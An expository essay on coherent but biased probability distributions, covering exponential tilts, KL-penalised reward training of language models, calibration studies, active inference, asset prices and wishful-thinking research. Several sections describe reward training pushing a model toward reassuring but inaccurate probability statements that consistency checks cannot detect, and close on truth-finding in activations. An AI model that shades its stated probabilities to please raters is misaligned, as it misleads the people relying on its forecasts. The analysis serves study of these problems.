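A subjectivist can object that the shifted predictor has done nothing wrong. Subjectivists such as de Finetti hold that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Dawid explains that such a forecast is not usually an estimate of some true probability, so there is no need to ask what the "true" chance of rain on a given day was. One predictor gives harm a prior of 0.20 and another gives it 0.05, so they disagree, but neither prior is biased in itself.

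The objection is correct that the two columns of probabilities don't show the first one to be right. If 5% of comparable projects cause harm, the predictor that starts from 0.05 is accurate, and the one that starts from 0.20 is biased toward caution. Every consistency check would give the same results whichever predictor was accurate.

Subjectivists can criticise a prior from the standpoint of another prior. Kadane imagines someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day. He grants that this person is coherent but, given his own beliefs about the weather, expects something the person considered impossible to happen within a few days.

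"Biased" therefore has to mean biased relative to some standard, and whoever uses the word should say which. The most obvious standard is the actual frequency of harm, which is a good one where outcomes are available, but someone must decide which projects to count. Dawid raises this difficulty about an earlier proposal to define the true probability of rain as its frequency on days alike in all relevant respects. He doubts that anyone could identify such days in practice, or that forecasters would agree on them. A company could compare a new project with all its past projects, all projects in its industry, or the three that used the same technology, and get a different frequency each time.

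Another standard is the distribution that the available evidence supports. Objective Bayesians hold that everyone with the same knowledge should assign the same probabilities, and have proposed various rules for choosing a prior. If one of these rules is right, a prior can be biased even when there are no outcomes to compare it with. But the rules sometimes give different priors, so a claim that a prior is biased depends on the case for the rule used to judge it.

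A third standard compares the predictor with itself. Suppose the company's analysts would assign a prior of 0.20 to a rival's project with the same design and safety record, but assign 0.05 to their own. Their interest in the project is not evidence about whether it is harmful, so the lower figure is biased by their own judgement. This sense of bias is the closest to wishful thinking, and it does not depend on knowing how often such projects cause harm. A prior can be biased in this sense and still be accurate, as the analysts' would be if 5% of such projects turned out to be harmful.

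## A predictor whose probabilities are weighted by reward

Lowering the prior probability of harm is one case of a more general distortion, in which a predictor assigns too much probability to whatever scores well on some scale. The scale might measure a company's profit, a rater's approval of a piece of text, or the value of extra money to an investor. If the predictor weights whole worlds by a single scale, its answers will be coherent.

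The general form is the exponential tilt. It starts from a reference distribution P and a score r(w) for each world w, with higher scores for more favoured worlds. The tilted distribution Q is

Q(w) = P(w) × exp(r(w)/b) / Z

where exp(x) is e to the power x, and Z is the sum of P(w) × exp(r(w)/b) over all worlds. The positive number b sets how weakly the score counts. If b is very large, every weight is close to 1 and Q is close to P. If b is very small, Q puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring worlds that P considers possible.

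The exponential of any number is positive, so no world gets a negative probability, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Q is therefore a probability distribution whatever the scores are.

In the project example, suppose harmless worlds score 1, harmful worlds score 0, and b is about 0.642. The weight on a harmless world is then exp(1/0.642), or about 4.75.

| World | P | Weight | P × weight | Q |
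|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and a warning | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.035 |
| Harm and no warning | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| No harm and a warning | 0.16 | 4.75 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| No harm and no warning | 0.64 | 4.75 | 3.04 | 0.76 |
| Total | 1 | | 4.00 | 1 |

The last column is identical to the shifted predictor's distribution, so lowering the prior on harm can produce the same answers as rewarding harmlessness.

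A tilt also changes the probabilities of events that the score does not depend on. It multiplies the probability of an event by the average weight of the worlds in that event, divided by the average weight of all worlds. The average weight is 3.0 for the warning worlds and 4.0 for all worlds, so the probability of a warning falls from 0.30 to 0.225, even though the score depends only on harm.

Checks based on Bayes' rule can't detect a tilt, because tilting and then conditioning on evidence gives the same result as conditioning and then tilting. Conditioning on a warning multiplies every world without a warning by zero and leaves the others alone, while tilting multiplies each world by its weight. Both then rescale, so the order doesn't matter. For example, conditioning the reference distribution on a warning gives 0.467 for harm and 0.533 for no harm. Multiplying the probability of no harm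 by 4.75 and rescaling gives 0.156 for harm, the same as conditioning the tilted distribution on a warning.

### When each question gets its own weighting

Coherence depends on using one set of weights for all questions. Suppose a predictor instead works out the honest probabilities for each question, multiplies the probability of the more welcome answer by 4.75, and rescales the results to sum to 1. It treats "no harm" as the welcome answer to a question about harm and "no warning" as the welcome answer to a question about warnings.

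The predictor gives harm a probability of 0.05, as before. It gives a warning a probability of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 4.75), or 0.083. By the same method, it gives a warning a probability of 0.329 if the project is harmful and 0.05 if it is harmless. Each of these probabilities passes the negation check, because the predictor rescales the probabilities of the two possible answers to sum to one. But together they fail the total-probability check, which requires the probability of a warning to be 0.05 × 0.329 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.064, rather than 0.083.

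A predictor could favour both outcomes coherently by weighting worlds. A world with one welcome feature would get a weight of 4.75, and a world with both would get 4.75², or 22.6. The probability of harm would then be 0.027 and the probability of a warning 0.058, and all the predictor's other answers would be consistent with these two. This predictor passes every consistency check, even though it is further from the reference distribution than the incoherent one on both questions.

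### Reward training with a penalty

Exponential tilts appear in the theory of how developers train language models. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and multiplying the probabilities of those that appear in a text gives the probability of the whole text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its texts get high scores from the reward model.

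A model optimized only for reward would ideally always produce the single highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and note that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers commonly prevent it by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model P. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q, P), which is the average of log(q(x)/P(x)) over texts x drawn from the new model q. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

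The training objective is the average reward minus b times this divergence:

J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − b Σ q(x) log(q(x)/P(x))

Since r(x) equals b × log exp(r(x)/b), the two sums combine into one:

J(q) = −b Σ q(x) log[ q(x) / (P(x) exp(r(x)/b)) ]

The denominator inside the logarithm is Z × Q(x), where Q is the exponential tilt of P. Taking Z out of the sum gives

J(q) = b log Z − b KL(q, Q)

Only the last term depends on q. It is zero when q equals Q and negative otherwise, so the tilt is the unique best distribution. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) adds that this term measures how far any other distribution falls short of the best value.

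The four worlds of the project example can stand in for four texts. The original distribution has an average reward of 0.80 and no penalty. A distribution that rules out harm entirely has an average reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.143, for a net of 0.857. The tilted distribution has an average reward of 0.95 and a penalty of 0.060, for a net of 0.890.

The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to work on control theory in the 2000s, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

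Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilt as Bayesian inference. The original model is the prior, the weight exp(r(x)/b) is the likelihood, and the tilted model is the posterior. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and b is 1, the tilted model is the original model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

The same interpretation explains why the shifted predictor looks reasonable. Dividing its weights by 4.75 turns them into 1 for harmless projects and 0.21 for harmful ones. An honest predictor would give the same answers if it were given the information that the project had passed an audit that passes every harmless project and 21% of harmful ones. A tester who sees only the answers can't know that the company held no such audit.

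### From texts to stated probabilities

A language model trained in this way may still state incoherent probabilities, because the theorem concerns the probabilities of texts. When someone asks a model how likely a project is to cause harm, the answer is itself a text, such as "20%", and training changes how often the model writes it.

Suppose the original model answers "20%" nine times in ten and "5%" once in ten. When asked how likely the same project is to be safe, it answers "80%" nine times in ten and "95%" once in ten. Raters find the "5%" answer reassuring, so the reward gives it 20 times the weight of "20%". They have no preference among the answers to the safety question. At the exact optimum of training, the model answers the first question with "5%" about 69% of the time and still answers the second with "80%" nine times in ten. Its most common answers now sum to 85% instead of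 100%, so they fail the simplest consistency check.

Both distributions over texts in this example are exact exponential tilts. But the proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the optimum has a separate normalizing constant Z for each prompt. A reward that scores one response at a time has no term for whether the answers to different prompts agree.

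Training doesn't reach the exact optimum either. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the tilted distribution with any setting of its parameters, so training can at best approximate it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes training as approaching Bayesian inference only as it converges, and reports that an explicit penalty often differs little in practice from stopping training early. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account doesn't explain some experimental results, including a regular relationship between the average reward and the distance from the original model.

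### Measured effects of reward training

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that training changes models' stated probabilities, though the direction of the change depends on the reward and the training method.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to reason before answering questions. The usual reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a model loses nothing by guessing. They found that training with this reward made the models' stated confidence less well calibrated. When they added a reward for calibration, calibration improved substantially, and accuracy remained strong on questions both similar to and different from the training questions. So reward training doesn't always damage a model's probabilities. Developers can make a model's confidence more accurate by rewarding accurate confidence, but they need to know the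 correct answers to score it.

The details of the training algorithm also affect calibration. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict outcomes that depend partly on chance, using synthetic data and real biological experiments. Two common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated predictions, but a third, GRPO, produced overconfident ones. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and divides their relative rewards by the standard deviation within the group. When they removed this division, the overconfidence disappeared, so the normalising step had made the models overconfident even though nobody had rewarded confidence.

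An overconfident predictor can be incoherent. Suppose a predictor squares the odds on every event it is asked about. A probability of 0.7 becomes 0.84 and a probability of 0.3 becomes 0.16, and these still sum to one. But if three candidates each have a one in three chance of winning an election, squaring the odds reduces each probability to 0.2, and the three sum to only 0.6.

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tried to measure whether models lean toward good outcomes. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked 16 models for the percentage probability of success and, separately, of failure. Their score, Skew, is the sum of the two answers minus 100. They call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen models had positive average scores, from 4.2 to 16.6 points, and the other two averaged −5.1 and −7.7.

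To study the effect of training, Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models, which had learned only to predict text, with the chat versions developers made from them. Scores fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, and rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family. The chat versions had gone through several kinds of further training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward. Some base models also often failed to give a readable answer. Only about 60% of responses from the two larger Llama base models were usable, and only 11% from a Mistral base model.

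The labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are harder to defend than the measurements. The formula for Skew simplifies to the sum of the two answers minus 100. A model that gives success 80% and failure 40% therefore scores +20, and so does one that gives success 40% and failure 80%. The sign depends on whether the two answers sum to more or less than 100%, not on which outcome the model favours. Cho and Koshiyama also report how far the average answer for each outcome lies from 50%, which does distinguish these two models. But the scenarios have no known true probabilities, so an average above 50% for success could be right.

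Skew is a negation check, so any coherent distortion, including the shifted predictor's, scores zero on it. One Qwen model's skew went from +16.1 before the additional training to −0.1 after it. The training may have made the model's answers more accurate, or it may have made them agree with each other while leaving a strong lean toward one outcome, since skew would be near zero in either case.

### Goals written as probabilities in active inference

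Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, uses the formal link between rewards and probabilities to describe action as well as perception. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, compares it with the standard economic picture, in which an agent has beliefs about the world and a utility function that measures how good each outcome is. In active inference, the agent has beliefs and a goal distribution, g, which assigns high probability to the observations the agent would like to receive.

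Levine's example is an animal whose goal distribution, g, puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. A low temperature is improbable under g, so the animal acts to avoid it. Suppose a person's g gives probability 0.9 to being warm and 0.1 to being cold. They expect to be warm with probability 0.8 if they put on a coat and 0.3 if they don't. The theory scores each action by the average of −log g over the observations the person expects, and lower scores are better. The coat scores 0.54 and going without scores 1.64, so the person puts on the coat.

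Levine points out that any bounded utility function on observations can be written as log g plus a constant, for a suitable distribution g. This g is the exponential of each observation's utility, rescaled, which makes it an exponential tilt of the uniform distribution with utility as the score.

The full theory also rewards actions for the information they are expected to provide. An old objection is that an agent trying only to avoid being surprised by its own predictions could sit in a dark, quiet room where nothing happens. The standard reply is based on this second term and the goal distribution.

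In the coat example, the question "How likely are you to be warm?" has three possible answers. The goal distribution gives 0.9, while the forecast gives 0.8 with a coat and 0.3 without one. Each number belongs to a coherent distribution, so a consistency test can't show whether a set of answers comes from the forecast or the goal.

In Levine's version, the goal distribution plays no part in updating beliefs, so the agent can want to be warm and still forecast the cold accurately. Other versions build the preference into the model. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) describes the agent's model of the world in active inference as "intrinsically biased" toward valuable observations. It contrasts this with control as inference, the framework behind the Bayesian view of reward training, which keeps the model of the world unbiased and adds a separate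 variable for whether behaviour is optimal. The bias is useful for choosing actions, but someone who read the biased distribution as a forecast would expect the agent to get what it wants more often than it will.

### Prices that combine belief with the value of money

Financial prices are a familiar example of probabilities weighted by value. Suppose that investors believe a market crash has a probability of 0.05, and that an extra pound would be worth three times as much to them after a crash as it would be otherwise. A ticket that pays £1 if there is a crash has an expected value to them of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. On the same scale, a pound paid whether or not there is a crash costs them 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10. They will therefore pay up to 0.15 / 1.10, or about £0.136, for the ticket.

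If we ignore interest, a ticket that pays £1 in a crash costs £0.136, as if the probability of a crash were 0.136. A ticket that pays £1 if there is no crash costs £0.864. The two prices sum to £1, so nobody can make a sure profit from them. If the investors' beliefs are accurate, the crash ticket loses 63% on average and the no-crash ticket gains 10%. Investors accept these returns because the crash ticket is insurance.

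Nau and McCardle (1991) show in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* that de Finetti's theorem applies to markets. If prices allow no arbitrage, meaning no sure profit, some probability distribution makes every asset's expected value match its price, after allowing for interest. Economists call this the risk-neutral distribution, because the prices would seem fair to someone who held those beliefs and didn't mind risk. Nau and McCardle explain that it can be read as an investor's actual probabilities multiplied by the value of extra money in each state, then rescaled to sum to one. This makes it an exponential tilt of the investor's probabilities, where r/b is the logarithm of that value.

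The weighting here raises the probability of the outcome investors fear, because they need money most when it happens. A reader who mistook the price for a forecast would think a crash nearly three times as likely as the investors do.

You can't tell from the price how much of it comes from belief. An investor who gives a crash a probability of 0.10, and values money 1.42 times as much after a crash as without one, would also pay £0.136. In a market with tickets on every state, investors trade until their products of probability and value agree, even if their beliefs differ.

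The same problem arises when someone offers an expert money to find out what she believes. Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, analysed three methods: lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. All three reveal the expert's true probability if she values every pound equally, but they can give a different number if she doesn't and also has a personal stake in the event. Suppose a manager thinks a project has a 20% chance of causing harm and will lose her job if it does. If money would be worth twice as much to her after losing her job, she will bet on harm as if its probability were (0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8), or one third. Nau and McCardle repeat Kadane and Winkler's warning that the people asked for a probability are often those with a stake in the event.

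Such a distortion does no harm if the same person's values go into the decision. Nau (1995) explains in *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities* that small bets reveal probabilities distorted by the value of money and utilities distorted in the reciprocal way. The two distortions cancel, so an adviser who knows both can still identify the person's best decision.

*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) gives a general method for moving a factor between probabilities and utilities without changing any choice. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. The method multiplies each outcome's probability by a positive factor that depends on its utility, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and divides the utility by the same factor. The ranking of options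 stays the same if the factor is 1 + βu, where u is the utility and β is a constant.

Suppose going ahead with a project is worth 1 if it is harmless and −2 if it is harmful, and stopping it is worth 0. With β = 5/14, the weighting factor is 19/14 for a harmless outcome and 4/14 for a harmful one, a ratio of 4.75. This weighting lowers the probability of harm after a warning from 0.467 to 0.156, the same value as for the shifted predictor. Dividing each utility by its factor gives about 0.74 for a harmless outcome and −7 for a harmful one.

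With the reference probability and the original utilities, the expected value of going ahead after a warning is 0.533 × 1 − 0.467 × 2, or −0.40. With the new probability and the new utilities, it is 0.844 × 0.74 − 0.156 × 7, or −0.47. Both values are negative, so the company should stop in either case. Before any trial, the expected values are +0.40 and +0.35, so it should go ahead in either case.

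A company makes a mistake if it combines the predictor's 0.156 probability of harm with its own utilities of 1 for no harm and −2 for harm. After a warning, it calculates an expected value of +0.53 and goes ahead. A low probability of harm is dangerous when the people who rely on it don't know that they would have to give harm a more negative utility to compensate.

### Every coherent distortion fits some goal

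Any coherent distribution can be written as another distribution weighted by some reward, so a biased distribution is not enough to infer the predictor's goal.

Let P and Q be any two distributions over the same worlds, neither of which gives any world a probability of zero. Define the score of each world as

r(w) = b × log(Q(w)/P(w))

Then exp(r(w)/b) equals Q(w)/P(w), and multiplying it by P(w) gives Q(w). The results already sum to one, so Q is the exponential tilt of P by this score. (The condition on zeros matters because no finite weight can raise a probability from zero or reduce a positive one to zero.)

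The score always exists, but it may make little sense as a goal. An example is the distorted predictor that forecasts warnings perfectly but understates the harm after them. With b set to 1, its four probabilities (0.036, 0.014, 0.264 and 0.686) give scores of −1.36 for harm with a warning, −1.46 for harm without one, +0.50 for a false alarm and +0.07 for a harmless project with no warning. It is more natural to say that this predictor attributes too many warnings to harmless causes than that its goal is a false alarm, the outcome with the highest score.

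The formula also works in reverse. Multiplying the shifted distribution's probabilities for the harmful worlds by 4.75 and rescaling recovers the reference distribution. The honest predictor is therefore the biased one tilted toward harm, but nobody would conclude from this that it hopes for harm.

Developers could even use such a score to make a model more accurate. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) works through a case in which the reward corrects the original model's probabilities. It is positive for outputs the model gives too little probability and negative for outputs it gives too much. The exact optimum of penalised reward training is then the desired distribution. If that distribution is the true one, the reward favours only accurate probabilities.

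The goal is even less certain when the tester has only the predictor's answers, because the tester doesn't know P. For any choice of score, one can divide each Q(w) by the corresponding weight and rescale to get a reference distribution from which that score would produce Q. The same answers are therefore compatible with a goal of causing harm, a goal of avoiding it, or no goal. Levine describes a similar limit for behaviour in general: without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour, because many pairs would lead to the same actions.

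An innocent mistake can produce a simple score too, so a simple score isn't necessarily better evidence of a goal than a complicated one. For the shifted predictor, a single number, 4.75, accounts for the change in all four worlds. If a filing error had randomly removed 79% of harmful projects from the company's records, a predictor that learned from the remaining records would find harm in 5% of them and give the same answers as the shifted predictor.

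A tester could distinguish the two explanations by asking about a rival's project with the same design and safety record. A predictor misled by incomplete records should give both projects the same probability of harm. If the probability is lower only when the company stands to profit, and ownership is no evidence about safety, then a goal is a much better explanation than incomplete records.

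## People who hold the beliefs that serve them best

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) works out how far people's beliefs will move from the evidence if they tend to believe what suits them. The agent in the model enjoys looking forward to good outcomes. Someone who expects to be rich next year is happier today, but she may also spend too much today. The model gives her the probabilities that best balance the pleasure of optimism against the harm from the mistakes it causes. Her beliefs are therefore distorted by design to serve her goals, and they are also coherent.

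### What the agent may believe

The model has a set of true probabilities, which serve as the reference distribution, and a set of subjective probabilities, on which the agent acts. She knows what each action would lead to in each state of the world and can be wrong only about how likely the states are. Her subjective probabilities must meet four conditions:

- After any history, the probabilities of the possible next events sum to one.
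- No probability is negative.
- The probability of a whole sequence of events is the product of the conditional probabilities of its steps.
- If an event is truly impossible, its subjective probability is zero.

All but the last of these conditions are ordinary laws of probability, so the agent's answers come from a single distribution and pass every consistency test. Only the condition on impossible events ties her beliefs to the facts, and it does so loosely. She may be certain that her lottery ticket will win, but she can't expect to win without a ticket. She may also treat a possible event as impossible.

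Of the distributions that meet these conditions, the agent's prior in the model is the one that maximises her well-being, meaning her average happiness over her lifetime, including anticipation. This average uses the true probabilities because they govern how her life actually goes. She keeps the same prior throughout and updates it by Bayes' rule. Brunnermeier and Parker note that if her beliefs were chosen again in every period, they would typically violate Bayes' rule from one period to the next.

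### Why a little optimism pays

Suppose an investor has £100 and can put any part of it into a venture that will either double the money or lose it. The true chance of success is 0.6. Her utility is the natural logarithm of her final wealth divided by £100, a standard way to represent someone who dislikes risk. If she believes the probability of success is p, her best choice is to invest a share 2p − 1 of her money, so with accurate beliefs she invests £20.

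Expected utility counts twice toward her well-being. While she waits, she enjoys the utility she expects, calculated with p. Later she gets the actual result, whose expected utility depends on the true chance of 0.6.

If p rises by one percentage point, her anticipation and her investment both increase. With £20 invested, she ends with £120 or £80, and the utilities of these outcomes differ by ln(120/80), or 0.405. Moving one point of probability from failure to success therefore adds about 0.004 to her anticipation. She also invests £2 more, which is a mistake, but it barely lowers her true expected utility, which is flat at £20 because that was the best amount. The gain from a small distortion is roughly proportional to its size (a first-order effect), while the loss is roughly proportional to its square (a second-order effect).

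| Probability of success | Amount invested | Gain in anticipation | Loss in true expected utility | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | £20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.61 | £22 | 0.0043 | 0.0002 | 0.0041 |
| 0.70 | £40 | 0.062 | 0.023 | 0.040 |
| 0.82 | £64 | 0.202 | 0.132 | 0.070 |
| 0.90 | £80 | 0.348 | 0.311 | 0.037 |

The net gain is greatest when the belief is about 0.82. An investor with this belief is as happy while she waits as if she were sure of ending up with £125, but her true prospects are worth only as much to her as a sure £89. With accurate beliefs, both figures would be £102.

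She overestimates the chance of the outcome from which her own position profits. If the true chance of success were 0.4 and she could bet against the venture, she would put the chance of success at 0.18.

The best belief is the value of p at which the marginal gain, ln(p/(1 − p)), equals the marginal loss, (p − 0.6)/(p(1 − p)). If anticipation counted half as much as results, the best belief would be 0.68 instead of 0.82, and if it counted a quarter as much, 0.63. If the investor had no decision to make, because someone had already invested a fixed £20 for her, optimism would do her no harm and her best belief would be that success was certain. The size of the distortion depends on how much she enjoys the belief and how much she loses by acting on it. A tester who knew the true probability, her preferences and the decision she faces could predict the distortion.

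### Investors who bet against each other

Brunnermeier and Parker prove that when a risky asset has a positive expected return above the safe rate, an investor with optimal beliefs either buys more of it than a rational investor would or bets against it. If her utility has no upper limit, she also buys assets that lose money on average, as long as they are skewed enough, like a lottery ticket with a small chance of a very large gain. She does this because a small stake lets her dream of a large prize. The same person can be cautious about investments that are not skewed.

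In a market, identical people with identical information can end up with opposite beliefs. Brunnermeier and Parker give an example in which a share pays 0.4 with probability 0.25 and 1.2 with probability 0.75. Rational investors would price it at 1, and none of them would hold it. With optimal beliefs, the price settles at 0.986. About 78% of the investors put the chance of the high payoff at 0.82 and buy the share, while the other 22% put it at 0.38 and bet against it. Both beliefs give the same well-being, and no investor holds the accurate belief of 0.75.

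### Savers who are always unlucky

In the paper's other main application, an agent earns an uncertain income and decides each year how much to spend. Her utility is quadratic, so her spending depends on the income she expects but not on how uncertain she is about it. False certainty makes the future more pleasant to think about without changing her decisions, so her optimal belief is that her future income is certain. Overestimating that income does change her decisions, so her optimal beliefs overestimate it only to a limited degree. She spends too much when young, and on average her spending falls as she ages.

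Her income each year is lower on average than she expected, but she doesn't learn from this. She doesn't know that every year's income is an independent draw from the same distribution, so she attributes each shortfall to bad luck. When her income differs from the figure she was certain of, an event she gave probability zero has occurred. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what she should believe after such an event, so the model has to specify it separately.

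She is more realistic when a mistake would do her serious harm. Over a very long life, overspending every year would be ruinous, and Brunnermeier and Parker show that as the horizon grows, her spending at any given age approaches that of a rational person. They also consider an offer to swap all her income for a fixed sum equal to its true expected value. A rational person would accept, since the swap removes the risk without lowering her expected income. The optimist refuses because she is certain she will earn more. If her income isn't very risky, refusing does her little harm and optimism remains optimal. If it is very risky, her optimal beliefs lead her to accept.

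The offer can therefore change her forecast even though it contains no information about her income. A tester could check for this effect by comparing the forecasts of similar people who did and did not get the offer.

### Can anyone choose a belief?

Brunnermeier and Parker agree that people can't decide to believe something because it would be pleasant. They describe the process that forms these beliefs as "hard-wired and subconscious", and their agent doesn't know that her beliefs may be biased. They suggest that people might approach a problem with too much optimism and then think harder about it when mistakes would do serious harm. People might also remember good outcomes better than bad ones, and so overestimate how often good outcomes happen.

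This answers the objection about conscious choice, but the process that sets the agent's beliefs still has to respond to the true probabilities, which she can't work out herself. A rough sense of the stakes might be enough to produce some optimism where it does little harm, but the exact optimum requires much more information. Brunnermeier and Parker call their account of the brain speculative.

Another objection is that optimists would lose their money to people with accurate beliefs. Brunnermeier and Parker reply that their agents are harder to exploit than people with a fixed bias, because their beliefs become more accurate as errors become more expensive. They add that many economic environments favour people who take more risk.

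Economists have also asked whether such a model predicts anything that ordinary preferences don't. Under the principle of revealed preference, we can distinguish two theories of someone's utility only if they imply different choices. Spiegler examines this principle in *On Two Points of View Regarding Revealed Preference and Behavioral Economics*, using models in which people get utility from their beliefs. For example, someone who knew that the venture's true chance was 0.6, but had a relative risk aversion of 0.27 instead of 1, would invest the same £64 as the optimistic investor. We therefore can't tell from one choice whether someone is optimistic or less averse to risk, just as we can't separate belief from the value of money using one price.

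A pattern of choices is more informative than a single choice. A person with accurate beliefs and ordinary risk aversion would never buy an asset that loses money on average unless it insured against some other risk, but the agent in Brunnermeier and Parker's model may buy one if its returns are skewed enough. Researchers can also ask people how likely they think an outcome is, and vary what they stand to gain or lose.

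### Experiments with shocks and losses

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory briefly saw a striped pattern and said whether it tilted left or right. One direction, which changed between blocks of trials, meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within eight seconds. The participants' answers had no effect on the shock, so they had no reason to misreport what they saw. They were right 72.3% of the time when the pattern was safe and 68.6% when it meant a possible shock.

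Three online experiments, with 1,054 people in total, used losses of money instead of shocks. Accuracy was lower for threatening patterns than for safe ones by about 17 percentage points with the same kind of pattern, 4 when people had to combine eight patterns, and 8 when they had to say whether an array contained more red or blue dots. Across all four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. The gap was larger when the patterns were harder to read.

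These results support the idea that people lean toward comforting beliefs, but not that they weigh the costs as Brunnermeier and Parker's agent does. Engelmann and colleagues derive a formula for the bias in their first experiment:

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

W is the difference between a person's confidence in the right answer when the pattern is safe and when it is threatening. Z is how bad the shock is, q is its probability after a threatening pattern, σ is the weight the person puts on anticipation, M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is any direct mental penalty for departing from the evidence. In Brunnermeier and Parker's basic model, λ is zero. Raising the prize from €1 to €20 should then cut the bias to a twentieth, as long as the formula doesn't push beliefs beyond 0 or 1. In the experiment, the gap in accuracy fell by only about 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

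A large mental cost could explain why the prize made so little difference. Brunnermeier and Parker mention such costs as a possible extension, and *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the Le Chatelier principle* (2022) applies the idea to saving by wishful thinkers. But under the formula, the bias would still be proportional to how bad the outcome is. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from £0.10 to £5, participants reported more anxiety (4.15 on a five-point scale, up from 3.39), but the gap grew by only 2.7 points, which again was not significant.

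In the dot task, where participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots, higher prizes did reduce the bias among those who sometimes counted. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias. Engelmann and colleagues therefore propose that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the quality of the evidence, but not beyond it. On this account, the ambiguity of the evidence best predicts the size of the distortion, and stakes matter mainly when they lead people to gather better evidence.

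An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Wishful Thinking* (2011), Mayraz showed people charts of an asset's past price and paid them for accurately predicting a later price. Those who would also gain from a high price predicted higher prices than those who would gain from a low one. The bias was smaller when the chart left less uncertainty, but it didn't depend on how much people were paid for accuracy. Mayraz had already proposed a rival model in *Priors and Desires* (2008), in which a Bayesian's beliefs lean toward outcomes with better payoffs. He assumes that adding the same amount to every payoff leaves the distortion unchanged, as in an exponential tilt.

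The effect doesn't appear everywhere. Engelmann and colleagues report that a later study failed to replicate Mayraz's result and found pessimism instead. They also report that Coutts (2019), in *Testing models of belief bias*, found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks. Their own fifth experiment, with 600 people, suggests that framing is one reason. People were about 14 points less accurate on the disappointing patterns when the outcomes were described as losses, but about 5 points more accurate on them when the same outcomes were described as gains. Some people in the gains version may have been hedging, since answering "no gain" would earn them an accuracy bonus if they missed the gain.

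All these tasks involve small sums or brief discomfort, and most allow only a quick judgement. They are weak evidence about whether people become more realistic when choosing a pension or insuring their income, where Brunnermeier and Parker's agent has much more to lose.

### Whether wishful people are coherent

Bias may be easier to detect in real people than in the agent in the model. In a laboratory test reported in *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024), every participant showed at least one identifiable bias in updating probabilities. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* reports that people changed their estimates of personal hazards more after good news than after bad news, while simulated Bayesian updates showed no such optimism. A consistency test could detect this kind of updating.

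Researchers disagree about how common this is. Engelmann and colleagues note that critics have attributed similar results about life events to ordinary Bayesian updating. Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, gave participants known priors from 1/6 to 5/6 so that he could compare their answers directly with Bayes' rule. He found no tendency to favour good news about money.

Melnikoff and Strohminger argue that even wishful updating can follow Bayes' rule. Their theory treats a person's emotional reactions as hidden information, as Borghi and Shankar (2025) explain in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*. If someone who wants a project to be safe feels relieved by an ambiguous report and takes the relief as evidence of safety, her new probability may follow correctly from everything she counts as evidence. A tester who knows only about the report would see a violation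 of Bayes' rule, but one who also asked how likely she was to feel relieved if the project were harmful might find her answers consistent.

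## A method that looked for truth by looking for consistency

A language model's internal states are easier to observe than the feelings that a person counts as evidence. Researchers can record its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use activations to identify the knowledge stored in a model without relying on the model's output.

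"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth in a model's activations instead of relying on what the model writes. A model that learns to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and a model that learns to please raters may write falsehoods the raters can't detect. CCS also doesn't need correct answers, which nobody may have for hard questions. Instead, it uses a consistency test to search for truth. The paper's idea is that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and few other features in a model are likely to behave this way, so CCS looks for a feature that does.

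### The loss function

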